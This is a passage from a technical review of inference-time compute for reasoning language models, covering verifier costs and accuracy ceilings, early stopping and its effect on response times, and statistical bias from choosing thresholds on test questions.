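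On AIME 2025, writing 32 solutions took 2.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs on average. Scoring all 32 with the small model took 4.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, or 2.0% of that. Scoring takes so little compute partly because the model reads only the final write-up and not the long reasoning before it. Checking all 32 once with Heimdall took 3.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, about 1.5 times as much as writing them. In the formula above, λ is therefore about 0.02 for the scoring model and 1.55 for Heimdall.

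Returning the solution that the low-compute verifier scored highest out of 32 gave 60.8% accuracy on AIME 2025, compared with 66.6% for a plain majority vote. In a large pool, some wrong solution is likely to get a very high score. Montgomery and colleagues therefore combined the scores with the vote. Adding up the scores of all solutions that share an answer gave 68.8%, and averaging them with a penalty for answers that few solutions reached gave 69.1%. The verifier added 2% to the compute, which is less than one more solution would have added, so these methods beat the plain vote by 2.2 and 2.5 points at practically equal compute.

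At equal compute, the combined methods also beat Heimdall up to 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, even when Heimdall uses its most efficient setting, two checks per solution. That is enough compute for about 34 scored solutions, or for eight or nine that Heimdall checks twice. Above that budget, more solutions add little, and Heimdall's more careful checks are worth the extra compute.

The largest advantage that Montgomery and colleagues report needs more caution. The combined methods were 15.3% more accurate than Heimdall when both had 13.8 minutes on one graphics processor. By their timings, writing one solution and checking it twice takes 13.8 minutes, and doing so for two solutions takes 13.9, so Heimdall seems to have had only one solution to choose from. At 15.7 minutes, about enough for four solutions, the advantage was 2.8%.

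### Checks that run alongside the reasoning

A verifier can also start before the answer is finished. In *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a copy of the model branches off after every 40 paragraph breaks and extracts the current state of the solution from the trace, such as the moves made so far in a maze. A program then checks this state against the rules of the task while the main run continues. If the program finds a violation, the system discards everything the model has generated since the branch, adds a note about the error, and lets the model continue from there.

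On a trace without errors, these checks add almost no waiting time, but they still use compute. Bhat and colleagues include the tokens generated for verification in their totals, which they give as a percentage of one ordinary reasoning run. They leave out the tokens that a larger model used to write the checking programs, since that happens only once per task. This is reasonable for a service that handles many similar requests, but for a task that comes up a few hundred times, the omitted tokens could add considerably to the compute per request.

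Bhat and colleagues used the same programs in a second method, which checks only finished answers and starts again after a rejection. The table compares the two methods using Qwen3-30B, with up to four attempts for each.

| Task | Checking finished answers: accuracy / tokens | Checking during reasoning: accuracy / tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 99.5% / 106% | 99.5% / 69% |
| ZebraLogic, largest puzzles | 97.4% / 145% | 99.5% / 117% |
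| Verina, writing code | 64.0% / 216% | 76.5% / 226% |
| Maze | 88.8% / 100% | 97.9% / 133% |
| SpatialMap | 74.8% / 100% | 85.3% / 154% |

In the first two rows, checking during reasoning is at least as accurate and uses fewer tokens, so it is better however accuracy is weighed against tokens. On Verina, it gains 12.5 points of accuracy for slightly more compute. When finished answers were checked on Maze and SpatialMap, token counts stayed at about 100% whether the method allowed two attempts or four. The final check must therefore have accepted practically every answer, including the 11% of Maze answers that were wrong, which left the extra attempts almost entirely unused.

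### Stopping at the first accepted answer

A simple way to use a verifier is to let the model try again until the verifier accepts an answer, and return that one. Its accuracy depends on three rates. Let *p* be the pass rate, which is the chance that one attempt at the question is right. Let *t* be the true acceptance rate, the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and *f* the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. On each attempt,

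- the verifier accepts a right answer with probability *a* = *tp*;
- it accepts some answer, right or wrong, with probability *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

If attempts are independent, the chance that the first acceptance comes on attempt *n* and is right is (1 − *s*)^(*n*−1) × *a*. Adding this up over at most *N* attempts gives

*S*_N = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

The first factor, *a*/*s*, is the chance that an accepted answer is right. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts anything within *N* attempts, and it approaches 1 as *N* grows. Since *a*/*s* doesn't depend on *N*, accuracy can't exceed *a*/*s* however many attempts are allowed.

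Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. On a question with a 20% pass rate, *a* is 0.18 and *s* is 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22, so the ceiling is 82%. On a question with a 2% pass rate, *a* is 0.018 and *s* is 0.018 + 0.049 = 0.067, so the ceiling is 27%. The table shows how accuracy approaches these ceilings and the accuracy a perfect verifier would achieve.

| Attempts allowed | 20% pass rate | Same, perfect verifier | 2% pass rate | Same, perfect verifier |
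|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0% | 20.0% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 58.2% | 67.2% | 7.9% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 98.8% | 20.2% | 33.2% |
| 100 | 81.8% | Over 99.9% | 26.8% | 86.7% |

With one attempt, the imperfect verifier makes little difference. With 100 attempts on the harder question, it loses 60 points.

The ceiling is easiest to see in odds. Accepting an answer multiplies the odds that it is right by *t*/*f*, which is 18 here. Odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% pass rate) become 18 to 4, and odds of 1 to 49 (a 2% pass rate) become 18 to 49. For accepted answers to be right 90% of the time on the harder question, *t*/*f* would have to be 441, so with *t* still at 90%, the verifier could accept only 0.2% of wrong answers.

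Hard questions also use more compute. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this rule needs 1/*s* attempts on average when there is no cap on attempts. That is 4.5 attempts for the question with a 20% pass rate and 14.9 for the one with a 2% pass rate. If each attempt includes one generative check with λ = 2, the totals are 13.6 and 44.8 units. With a scoring model at λ = 0.02, they are 4.6 and 15.2. On a question the model can never solve, the rule still stops after 20 attempts on average, always with a wrong answer.

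Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the same formula for a system that draws all *N* answers and returns a random one of those the verifier accepted. Stopping at the first acceptance is therefore as accurate as that system. Iyengar simulated the saving on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, with the public tests as the verifier and the pass and acceptance rates measured on real programs. With a budget of 256 units per problem, stopping early solved 15.2% of the problems and used 75% of the budget, while using the whole budget solved 15.3%. When the saved compute went to problems that still had no accepted program, the share solved rose to 16.0%.

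These savings leave out the verifier's compute, because Iyengar treats running tests as using none. That is a fair approximation for short programs but not for test suites that take minutes to run.

### Measuring the ceiling on real verifiers

The formula applies to one question at a time, and using average rates in it can give badly misleading results. If half of the questions have a 20% pass rate and half have 2%, the ceilings average 54%, but putting the mean pass rate of 11% into the formula gives 69%. Iyengar found a related problem with the verifier's rates, which also vary with question difficulty. On GPQA with 64 solutions per question, a forecast from pooled rates predicted that extra checks would add 10.0 points, but they added 4.8. A forecast that used each question's own rates predicted 4.6.

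The false acceptance rate also depends on the model that writes the answers. Iyengar used the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, as the verifier and a larger set of tests as the ground truth. The original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Better models make subtler mistakes, so an operator who changes models has to measure the rate again.

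Asking several judges doesn't necessarily help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar used eight language models to judge answers from Llama-3.1-70B. On MATH-500, one randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, so an acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only 1.8. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A majority vote over nine random calls raised acceptance of right answers to 95.5% and of wrong answers to 53.4%. Acceptance of wrong answers grew by the larger factor, which is the condition under which extra calls lower the ceiling. In practice the effect was tiny, between −0.3 and +0.1 points.

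On GPQA, nine calls did raise accuracy, by 1.2 points with 4 solutions per question, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. But those comparisons hold the number of solutions fixed. Iyengar assumes that a judge call takes as much compute as a solution, so using nine calls instead of one raises the compute per solution from 2 units to 10. At equal total compute, always using nine calls ended 3.84 points below the best configuration, while always using one call ended 2.58 points below. Leaving out the verifier's compute again reverses the ranking. Using more calls would compare better if each judge call took less compute than Iyengar assumes.

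A verifier's rejections of correct answers reduce accuracy most when the budget is small. Iyengar also examined a software agent on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, with a language model judging each proposed fix. With one attempt per issue and an acceptance threshold of 0.5, the judge lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct fixes and the agent could not try again. A system that returned the rejected fixes anyway would still have resolved 32.5% of issues.

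### Many questions sharing one budget

When a verifier ends work on solved questions, the operator must still choose which unsolved question to try next. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, studied this choice by replaying stored answers, first with a verifier that makes no mistakes and uses no compute. The baseline, round-robin, gives each unsolved question one attempt in turn. If the operator knows nothing about the individual questions, no policy can do better on average, since the question with the fewest failures is always the best to try next.

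Bae then added a prior, an estimate of each question's pass rate from a related model's earlier runs on the same questions. Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing what to try next, randomly draws a plausible pass rate for each unsolved question from its current estimate and attempts the question with the highest draw. Each failure lowers that question's estimate, so the method soon stops attempting questions that look hopeless.

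The hardest workload was 128 MATH problems with Pythia-1.4B, a small model that solves 1.3% of them per attempt. With an average of 16 attempts per problem, round-robin solved 14% and Thompson sampling with the prior solved 27%. Two other policies gained about as much with the same prior. Thompson sampling without the prior was 0.2 points below round-robin, so the gain came from the prior's information about the problems.

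Collecting this information also takes compute. Bae doesn't count the compute used for earlier runs, because developers repeatedly run new versions of a model on the same benchmarks and training problems. A service that answers new questions has no such runs. When Bae drew fresh samples from a smaller model and counted their compute, Thompson sampling did worse than round-robin on the same workload, by 1.0 point with 4 samples per problem and 7.9 points with 32. Using difficulty ratings from strong language models improved results by at most 1.7 points with the Pythia models. Those ratings predict well which problems are hard for a strong model, but not which ones a weak model fails.

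The gain depends on the quality of the prior. Bae added noise to the prior and measured its rank correlation with the true pass rates. At a correlation of 0.93, the gain was 12.2 points. It fell to 4.2 points at 0.67 and 0.6 points at 0.42. At 0.29, the result was slightly worse than with round-robin.

A common alternative is to give harder questions more attempts, but beyond a certain difficulty the extra attempts add little. If an operator fixes the number of attempts in advance, the 17th adds *p*(1 − *p*)¹⁶ to the chance of solving a question with pass rate *p*. This is 0.6 percentage points at a 20% pass rate, 1.4 at 2% and 0.1 at 0.1%. On workloads that the model mostly fails, the best published rule of this kind captured at most 13% of the possible gain over giving every question the same number of attempts, even when Bae supplied it with the true pass rates.

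Bae also surveyed 221 papers on dividing inference compute among questions. At least 13 of them give the hardest questions the most attempts and make no exception for hopeless ones. This count is rough, since language models did much of the coding and a second coder agreed on 41 of 50 papers. The survey also recorded whether each paper counts the compute used to produce the signal that guides its decisions, and whether it uses separate data for making those decisions and for evaluation. Bae reports no totals for either, so the survey doesn't show how often papers fail to take these steps.

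### When false acceptances empty the pool

Bae repeated the experiment with verifiers that make mistakes. The table shows how many points Thompson sampling with the prior gained over round-robin, again with 16 attempts per question.

| Workload | No false acceptances | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | +11.1 | +10.1 | +6.7 | +0.6 |
| MATH, Pythia-6.9B | +11.7 | +8.8 | +7.3 | +0.3 |
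| MATH, Gemma-2B | +3.4 | +3.4 | +1.9 | 0.0 |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-8B | +3.3 | +2.7 | +1.9 | +0.3 |

Rejecting 20% of right answers, by contrast, hardly changed the gains.

The gain disappears at 5% because nearly every question has left the pool by the end, so the order of the attempts no longer matters. A question leaves the pool once the verifier accepts an answer, whether or not the answer is right. With Pythia-1.4B, round-robin solved 12.7% of the problems and returned wrong answers on another 79.4%.

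The tolerable error rate can be estimated in advance. A question takes 1/*s* attempts on average to leave the pool, so the gain disappears once the average of 1/*s* over all questions falls to the number of attempts available per question. With 16 attempts, Bae calculates that this happens at a false acceptance rate of 5.5% for Pythia-1.4B. Half of the possible gain is lost at about 1.6% with 16 attempts and at 0.4% with 64, so allowing more attempts requires a stricter verifier.

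A stricter threshold does not solve the problem if it also makes the verifier reject most right answers. Bae tested stored reward-model scores on problems that Llama-3.1-8B solves less than 30% of the time, with two attempts per problem. Most of the reward models barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones on these problems. The best, a Qwen model on MATH-500, accepted 54% of right answers when its threshold was set to accept 5% of wrong ones. Round-robin then solved 12.6% of the problems and returned wrong answers on 7.2%. With the threshold set to accept 1% of wrong answers, the model accepted only 15% of right ones, and round-robin solved 3.5% of the problems and returned wrong answers on 1.5%. With a perfect verifier, round-robin would have solved 25.6%. Cutting the false acceptance rate to a fifth raised the share of accepted answers that were right only from 64% to 70%, because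 the ratio of the two acceptance rates, *t*/*f*, rose only from about 11 to 15.

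## From tokens saved to response times

DEER requests a trial answer at words like "wait" and stops the reasoning if the model is confident in that answer. Researchers disagree about whether this saves any time. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* and measured 27.9% to 40.1% lower latency than with full reasoning. *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, which introduced the competing method PUMA, reports that DEER ran at 0.52 to 0.71 times the speed of full reasoning, so a question took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long.

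Token counts don't explain the slowdown. In the same study, DEER cut tokens, counting those in its trial answers, by 21.5% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 11.9% with a 14-billion-parameter one. If response time had fallen in proportion to tokens, DEER would have been 1.27 times as fast as full reasoning with the smaller model and 1.14 times as fast with the larger one.

### Why DEER can save tokens and lose time

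In its simplest form, DEER pauses the reasoning for every trial answer. Yang and colleagues acknowledged this delay in the first version of their paper, from April 2025, and proposed branch-parallel decoding to reduce it. The model writes the trial answer while continuing its reasoning, generating one token of each per step, and a special attention mask keeps the two separate. If confidence is low, the system drops the trial answer and loses little time. Their later poster reports that branch-parallel decoding made DEER even faster.

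The public code may not have included that improvement. A copy of Yang and colleagues' code page offered a version for vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, but listed branch-parallel decoding as coming soon. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* used vLLM and ran competing methods from their official code where available, so it probably timed DEER without parallel branches.

In *When Is Thinking Enough?*, Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026) also found DEER slower than full reasoning. They compared it in vLLM with their own method, DTSR, which asks the model to rate whether its reasoning is sufficient. The token counts match their results for Qwen3-14B.

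| Task and method | Tokens | Seconds | Tokens against full reasoning | Time against full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, full reasoning | 4,480 | 3.1 | – | – |
| MATH-500, DEER | 2,601 | 4.2 | −42% | +35% |
| MATH-500, DTSR | 2,247 | 1.9 | −50% | −39% |
| AMC 2023, full reasoning | 6,562 | 8.3 | – | – |
| AMC 2023, DEER | 4,514 | 15.6 | −31% | +88% |
| AMC 2023, DTSR | 3,975 | 6.2 | −39% | −25% |

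These times look like the running time of a whole batch divided by the number of questions, so they probably measure server throughput rather than how long a user would wait. Writing 4,480 tokens in 3.1 seconds means more than 1,400 tokens per second, much faster than a model of this size normally writes a single trace.

Xiang and colleagues attribute DEER's slowness to synchronous batching, in which all questions in a batch must reach the same stage before any can continue. Suppose three traces reach their next "wait" after 100, 300 and 1,000 tokens. The first two sit idle until the third arrives. In 1,000 steps, the server has room to write 3,000 tokens but writes only 1,400, so each token takes about 2.1 times as long as it would with every place filled. In the table, DEER's time per token was 2.3 times that of full reasoning on MATH-500 and 2.7 times on AMC. Ordinary serving software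 avoids most of this waste by immediately giving each free place to another request.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* gives frequent probing as the cause instead. This can't be the whole explanation, because DTSR also interrupts the model at words like "wait", as often as every 64 tokens, and still saved time. But the frequency of checks matters. When Xiang and colleagues allowed checks less than 64 tokens apart, DTSR became slower because it made more of them. It also became slower with wider spacing, because it missed good places to stop.

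PUMA requests trial answers only where a small detector finds repetitive reasoning. It was 1.40 times as fast as full reasoning with the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.28 times as fast with the 14-billion-parameter one. If response time had fallen in proportion to tokens, these figures would have been about 1.55 and 1.33, so most of the token savings became time savings.

Synchronous batching doesn't slow down a system that handles one question at a time. If Yang and colleagues timed DEER on one question at a time, or with parallel branches, both sets of results could be right. Running DEER's rule on the same machine with and without synchronous batches would show how much of the disagreement comes from the software.

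### When a stopping rule uses more than full reasoning

A method can also be slow because it doesn't save tokens. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, DEER used an average of 28,931 tokens per question with an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 7,001 for full reasoning. DynaSor, which requests an answer at regular intervals, used about three times as many tokens as full reasoning on programming problems with the 7-billion-parameter model.

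A limit on the number of probes prevents much of this. *DoubtLess* (2026) reran DEER with at most ten trial answers per question, after which the model reasons without interruption. On programming problems, each trial may run to 1,024 tokens, so the ten trials can total 10,240 tokens. Without such a limit, a rule that probes every 128 tokens makes 255 probes before a trace reaches a cap of 32,768 tokens. At 20 tokens per probe, that adds 5,100 tokens to a request that was already among the slowest.

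### Timing all the policies in one queue

Dong and colleagues timed stopping policies in a setup without synchronous batches. They served Qwen3-8B in vLLM and used the static budget and trained rule they had calibrated to a 5% error limit. Each task had 167 questions. The server handled 16 requests at once and took them from a single queue that mixed all the policies, so no policy benefited from a less busy server.

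The server branched each probe from its cache, and no request had to wait for the others. Mean response time fell in proportion to the number of generated tokens, and the time per token was between 0.98 and 1.01 times that of full reasoning.

The probes were also short and infrequent. A full trace on MMLU-Pro averaged 3,062 tokens and passed 8.2 checkpoints, with 4.8 tokens per probe. Probing every 128 tokens would have interrupted a trace of that length 23 times. The experiment therefore shows that token savings can become time savings when the server can branch from its cache and probes are rare, but not that they will when a rule uses frequent or long probes.

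This measurement also leaves out some benefits of stopping early. The number of simultaneous requests was fixed at 16 and the queue was mixed, so when a request finished sooner, another took its place and the load stayed the same. Applying the rule to all of a service's traffic could shorten its queues as well.

### Why a static budget helps the slowest requests most

On MMLU-Pro, the static budget saved somewhat more tokens than the trained rule, and its advantage was larger among slow requests. The 90th-percentile response time was 139 seconds with full reasoning, 63 with the trained rule and 48 with the static budget. The static budget cut that time by 65%, although it saved only about 31% of the tokens.

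A static budget saves tokens only on long traces, because it cuts every trace that exceeds the budget to the same length and leaves shorter ones unchanged. A trained rule also saves tokens on short traces whose answers settle early, but it lets a trace continue while the answer looks doubtful, and some of those traces run to the cap.

A trained rule can't easily get the same worst case by adding a cap. With a cap of *B* tokens, the rule loses any question that the model would solve only after that point, unless it stops earlier, while the model briefly has the right answer. The capped rule therefore loses nearly all the questions that a static budget of *B* tokens loses, and possibly others. Under a given error limit, its cap can be little, if any, shorter than the shortest static budget that meets the limit.

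This argument applies to the slowest request, but at the 90th percentile a trained rule could still be faster if it stopped more than 90% of requests before they reached the static budget.

Dong and colleagues also tested a version of the trained rule whose calibration could choose a cap of 512 to 8,192 tokens, or no cap. It saved an average of 20.5% of tokens over the 15 settings, compared with 22.7% for the rule without this choice. Each of the six options had to pass a stricter test because they shared the permitted chance of error. An operator with a fixed deadline could avoid this by choosing one cap in advance.

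### Equal averages, unequal queues

Slow requests also delay the requests behind them. For a server that handles one request at a time, with requests arriving at random, a standard result in queueing theory gives the average wait before a request starts:

*W* = *r* E[*S*²] / (2 (1 − *r* E[*S*])).

Here *r* is the number of arrivals per unit of time, *S* is the time a request takes, and E is the average. If two policies have the same mean request time, their waits differ only because of E[*S*²], the average of the squared times. A few long requests raise this average steeply.

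The strict rule from the opening example used 500 tokens on 40 questions, 2,000 on 50 and 4,000 on 10. Its mean is 1,600 tokens and the average of its squares is 3.7 million. A static budget of 1,600 tokens per question would have the same mean but an average square of 2.56 million, so requests would wait 45% longer to start under the strict rule. Servers that handle many requests at once reduce this effect, but long requests still occupy places that others could use.

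### Switching the cache off

In one control experiment, Dong and colleagues switched off the prefix cache, so the server had to reprocess the preceding text at every probe and every time it resumed the reasoning. The amount of text depends on the checkpoints. If the trained rule stops at 2,048 tokens, it has made nine probes and resumed eight times, and the server has reprocessed 11,264 reasoning tokens, compared with 2,048 for a static budget of the same length.

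Servers read existing text much faster than they write new text because they can process many of its tokens at once. If reading a token takes 1% of the time needed to write one, reprocessing adds about 5.5% to the time needed to write 2,048 tokens under the trained rule and 1% under the static budget. If reading a token takes 10%, as it might on a busy server, reprocessing adds 55% and 10%.

Switching the cache off tends to increase tail response times more than the mean, because longer traces require more reprocessing. A trace that continues past the checkpoint at 8,192 tokens has required 56,320 tokens of reprocessing, five times as much as one that stops at 2,048.

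Bhat and colleagues avoid pauses by running their checks beside the main trace, but they make an exception for agents. Before an action that changes data, the system waits for the check, because it can't undo the action by discarding text. The check then adds directly to the response time.

### Drawing answers one at a time or all at once

With repeated sampling, a stopping rule can save most of the compute and still make users wait longer. A fixed vote can draw all 40 answers at once and return after one round. A rule that draws one answer at a time and stops after an average of five uses an eighth of the compute, but it takes five rounds on average and can take up to 40.

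Drawing answers in groups avoids most of the delay. Suppose the server draws one answer at a time, and the rule stops after 4 answers on 91 of 100 questions, after 12 on another 8, and after all 40 on the last one, for an average of 5 answers per question. Now suppose the server draws five answers at once and applies the rule after each group, and that a lead large enough to stop is still large enough at the end of the group.

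| Method | Mean answers | Mean rounds | 95th percentile of rounds | Most rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 at once | 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One at a time | 5 | 5 | 12 | 40 |
| Five at a time | 6.15 | 1.23 | 3 | 8 |

Sampling answers in groups of five takes 1.15 more answers per question but cuts the mean number of rounds by three quarters. The gain is smaller when answers seldom agree. For GPT-4 on MATH, the window rule used an average of 42.4 samples in windows of eight, which would have taken 5.3 rounds.

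A round lasts until its longest answer is finished, so rounds vary in length. Suppose 90% of answers take 1,000 tokens and 10% take 4,000, independently of each other. On average, a single answer takes 1,300 tokens, the longest of five takes 2,229, and the longest of 40 takes 3,956. The mean waiting time is then about 6,500 token steps when answers are generated one at a time, 2,740 in groups of five, and 3,956 with all 40 at once. In this case, groups of five would be faster than the fully parallel vote and would use less than a sixth as many answers.

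The parallel vote also needs a server that can handle 40 requests at once. With room for 16, as in the experiment by Dong and colleagues, 40 answers take three rounds even if nobody else is using the server. In *Pacing Branch Parallelism in LLM Serving*, Gandhi, Hari and colleagues (2026) found that starting all available branches at once lengthens each generation step for every request in the batch, while a cautious fixed limit gives up much of the benefit of running in parallel. DEER's parallel trial answers have the same problem. A test on an otherwise idle server would miss the slowdown for other users.

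### How many requests a percentile needs

A mean response time can be far from what most users experience. *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (2026) measured a mean of 417 seconds for DEER without branch-parallel decoding, but half of the requests finished within 240 seconds and one in twenty took more than 1,356 seconds.

A timing study should therefore report the mean, the median and the 90th and 99th percentiles. It should also report the hard cap and the share of requests that reach it, because the cap can determine the upper percentiles. Full reasoning with Qwen3-8B reached the cap on 4.2% of MMLU-Pro questions and 7.7% of AQuA questions. The 99th percentile on both tasks, and the 95th on AQuA, is therefore roughly the time needed to generate the maximum number of tokens. Doubling the cap would raise these percentiles even if the model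 and the stopping rule stayed the same.

Estimating the upper percentiles also takes many requests. For each percentile, the table shows how many of 167 requests are expected to exceed its true value, and how many requests a test needs for a 95% chance that at least one does.

| Percentile | Expected beyond it, of 167 | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90th | 16.7 | 29 |
| 95th | 8.4 | 59 |
| 99th | 1.7 | 299 |

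With 167 questions, the estimated 99th percentile of response time depends on the slowest one or two requests. There is a 19% chance that none of the 167 is slower than the true 99th percentile, and the test then underestimates it. Even a test with 299 requests is only likely to include one that slow, and it takes 1,000 to include about ten.

The 90th percentiles from Dong and colleagues are more reliable, but not exact. With 167 requests, a 95% interval for the 90th percentile runs roughly from the 25th slowest response time to the 9th slowest. For a static budget that cuts off at least 25 traces, these times are nearly equal, so the estimate is precise. For full reasoning, they can be far apart, which makes the estimate less precise. Rerunning the same questions would reduce noise from the server but wouldn't add new hard questions, and the questions that were slow the first time would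 probably be slow again.

### Deadlines

Some services have to answer within a fixed time. *Controlling Inference-Time Compute for SLO-Aware Early Exit in Reasoning Model Serving* (Li, 2026) describes how such deadlines conflict with reasoning traces that can run to tens of thousands of tokens. DynaSor, which is both a serving system and a stopping rule, handles this conflict through scheduling. It tracks each request's progress with a measure called Certaindex, based for example on the agreement among provisional answers, and uses it to decide which requests should get more compute. Stopping one request early therefore frees capacity for another.

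For a service with a deadline, a useful measure is the share of requests answered correctly in time. The table shows this share for the opening example, assuming every token takes the same time and no request queues.

| Policy | Correct within the time for 1,000 tokens | Correct within the time for 2,500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens for every question | 60% | 60% |
| 2,000 tokens for every question | 0% | 90% |
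| Imperfect rule, loose threshold | 60% | 80% |
| Imperfect rule, strict threshold | 40% | 90% |

With the longer deadline, the strict rule does as well as the 2,000-token budget, although its 95th-percentile response time is twice as high. Its late requests are the 10 hopeless questions, which neither policy answers correctly. With the shorter deadline, the loose rule does better than the strict one because it stops sooner on easy questions. This measure counts an answer that arrives just after the deadline the same as one that never arrives, so an operator who prefers a late correct answer to none would also need the percentiles.

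## Choosing thresholds on the test questions

A stopping rule's accuracy, compute savings and response times all depend on its threshold. If researchers try many thresholds on the test questions and report the one that scored best, part of its score is luck that does not carry over to new questions, so the reported result is too good on average. Statisticians call this selection bias or the winner's curse.

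The bias also arises when researchers pick the threshold that saves the most compute while keeping accuracy close to the baseline's, as in the CGES study. Some thresholds meet this condition only because of chance results on a few questions.

### The best of 20 equal settings

Suppose 20 settings of a stopping rule all have a true accuracy of 70%, and researchers test them on 30 questions, the size of the AIME 2024 benchmark. Each setting's score then has a standard deviation of 8.4 percentage points. If the settings made their errors independently, the best of the 20 scores, calculated from the binomial distribution, would be about 85% on average, which is 15 points too high.

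In practice, all the settings are tested on the same questions and tend to get the same ones right or wrong. Suppose every setting gets 18 of the 30 questions right and 6 wrong, and the other 6 are toss-ups that each setting gets right half the time. Each setting's true accuracy is still 70%, but chance affects only the toss-ups. The best of the 20 settings gets an average of 5.2 toss-ups right instead of 3, so its measured accuracy is about 7 points too high.

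The table shows the average inflation of the best score, in percentage points. The last column assumes 500 questions with the same proportions of easy, hard and toss-up questions.

| Settings tried | 30 questions, independent errors | 30 questions, 6 toss-ups | 500 questions, 100 toss-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.5 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 14.8 | 7.2 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 19.3 | 9.3 | 2.5 |

Thresholds replayed on the same stored traces often give even more similar results, because neighbouring thresholds tend to stop a trace at the same checkpoint. This reduces the inflation further, but doesn't eliminate it unless all the thresholds give correct answers to the same questions.

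Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured the effect on real answers. They ran one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in eight configurations, which differed in temperature, prompt examples and whether the model reasoned step by step. They used accuracy on 4,000 MMLU-Pro questions as each configuration's true accuracy, then repeatedly picked the highest-scoring configuration on small random samples. When all eight were tested on the same 64 questions, the winning score was on average 3.1 points above the true accuracy of the best configuration. The winner's true accuracy was 0.4 points below that of the best configuration, so its score was about 3.5 points too high.

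When each of the eight configurations got its own 8 questions, 64 in total, the winning score was 18.9 points above the best true accuracy. Most of the increase comes from having so few questions per configuration. The largest overestimate among the eight averaged 24.1 points with 8 separate questions each and 5.2 points when all eight shared the same 64. With 64 separate questions each, it would be roughly 8.5 points, so sharing the questions reduces this overestimate by about 40%.

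Shared errors may also explain why image-recognition researchers could reuse one test set for years with little harm. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found that pairs of classifiers were both right or both wrong on an average of 85% of ImageNet images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. But their test set had 50,000 images, and reusing a benchmark of 30 questions is much riskier.

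### Reading a budget off a curve

A plot of accuracy against compute can lead to the same bias even if its authors don't single out any point, because readers choose one from it. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) studies this problem for best-of-*k* sampling, in which a model draws *k* answers and a verifier picks the one to return. Its main example uses 100 MMLU-Pro questions and every budget from 1 to 64 samples. One pass draws 64 answers to each question, or 6,400 in total. This gives an unbiased estimate at every budget, because the first *k* answers show what a budget of *k* would return.

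Each of the 64 estimates is right on average, but a reader who picks the highest tends to pick one that is too high. Ordinary 95% intervals don't correct for this, because their 95% coverage holds only for a budget chosen in advance. The interval around the highest estimate is more likely than the others to miss the true value. If the 64 intervals were independent, the chance that all of them contain the true value would be 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. The real chance is higher because neighbouring budgets usually return the same answer. For example, the best of 40 samples is already among the first 32 at least 80% of the time.

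The reader needs a band that has a 95% chance of containing the true curve at every budget at once. Such a band has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at the chosen budget, however the reader chose it. The reader can also rule out a budget as the best one if its upper limit is below the lower limit at another budget.

Such a band takes many more answers than an interval for a single budget chosen in advance. Sarkar and Baichoo needed 192,000 answers, or 30 passes, for a band of plus or minus 1/32 (3.1 percentage points), using a fixed design based on exact binomial intervals. The standard formula for a single budget gives about 10 passes.

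### Question variance and within-question variance

Much of that compute goes towards the wrong kind of uncertainty. Let *p* be the chance that the returned answer to a particular question is right, and θ the average of *p* over the benchmark. For a randomly chosen question, the variance of the result splits into two parts:

θ(1 − θ) = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p* across questions.

The first part, within-question variance, arises because the model may answer the same question differently next time. The second, question variance, arises because some questions are easier than others. In the toss-up example, the total is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, of which 0.05 is within-question variance from the toss-ups and 0.16 is question variance. Sarkar and Baichoo found a similar split on real benchmarks. Across 185 sets of stored answers, question variance typically made up about three quarters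 of the total at a budget of 64.

If the aim is to measure accuracy on these 100 questions, asking every question equally often removes the question variance. But this alone doesn't narrow the binomial interval, because it depends only on the total number of right answers.

Sarkar and Baichoo's paired audit can benefit from the lower variance. It draws two fresh series of answers to each question and counts how often one returns a right answer and the other a wrong one. On average, the share of questions where they disagree is exactly twice the within-question variance. In the toss-up example, the two series disagree on an average of 3 of the 6 toss-ups, which is 10% of the 30 questions, or twice the variance of 0.05. The audit updates its band after each pair with a betting method like the one in CES, so it can stop as soon as the band is narrow enough. It also stops drawing long series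 once the largest budgets are settled.

On the 100 questions, the paired audit needed an average of 79,133 answers over three runs, 41% of the number the fixed design needed. Generating them cost $1.91 instead of $4.61.

Even this band is too wide for some decisions. Going from 1 sample to 64 raised accuracy by only 3.1 points, from 73.6% to 76.7%. If the accuracy measured at each limit can be off by 3.1 points, comparing two limits can't reliably show that drawing more than one sample helps.

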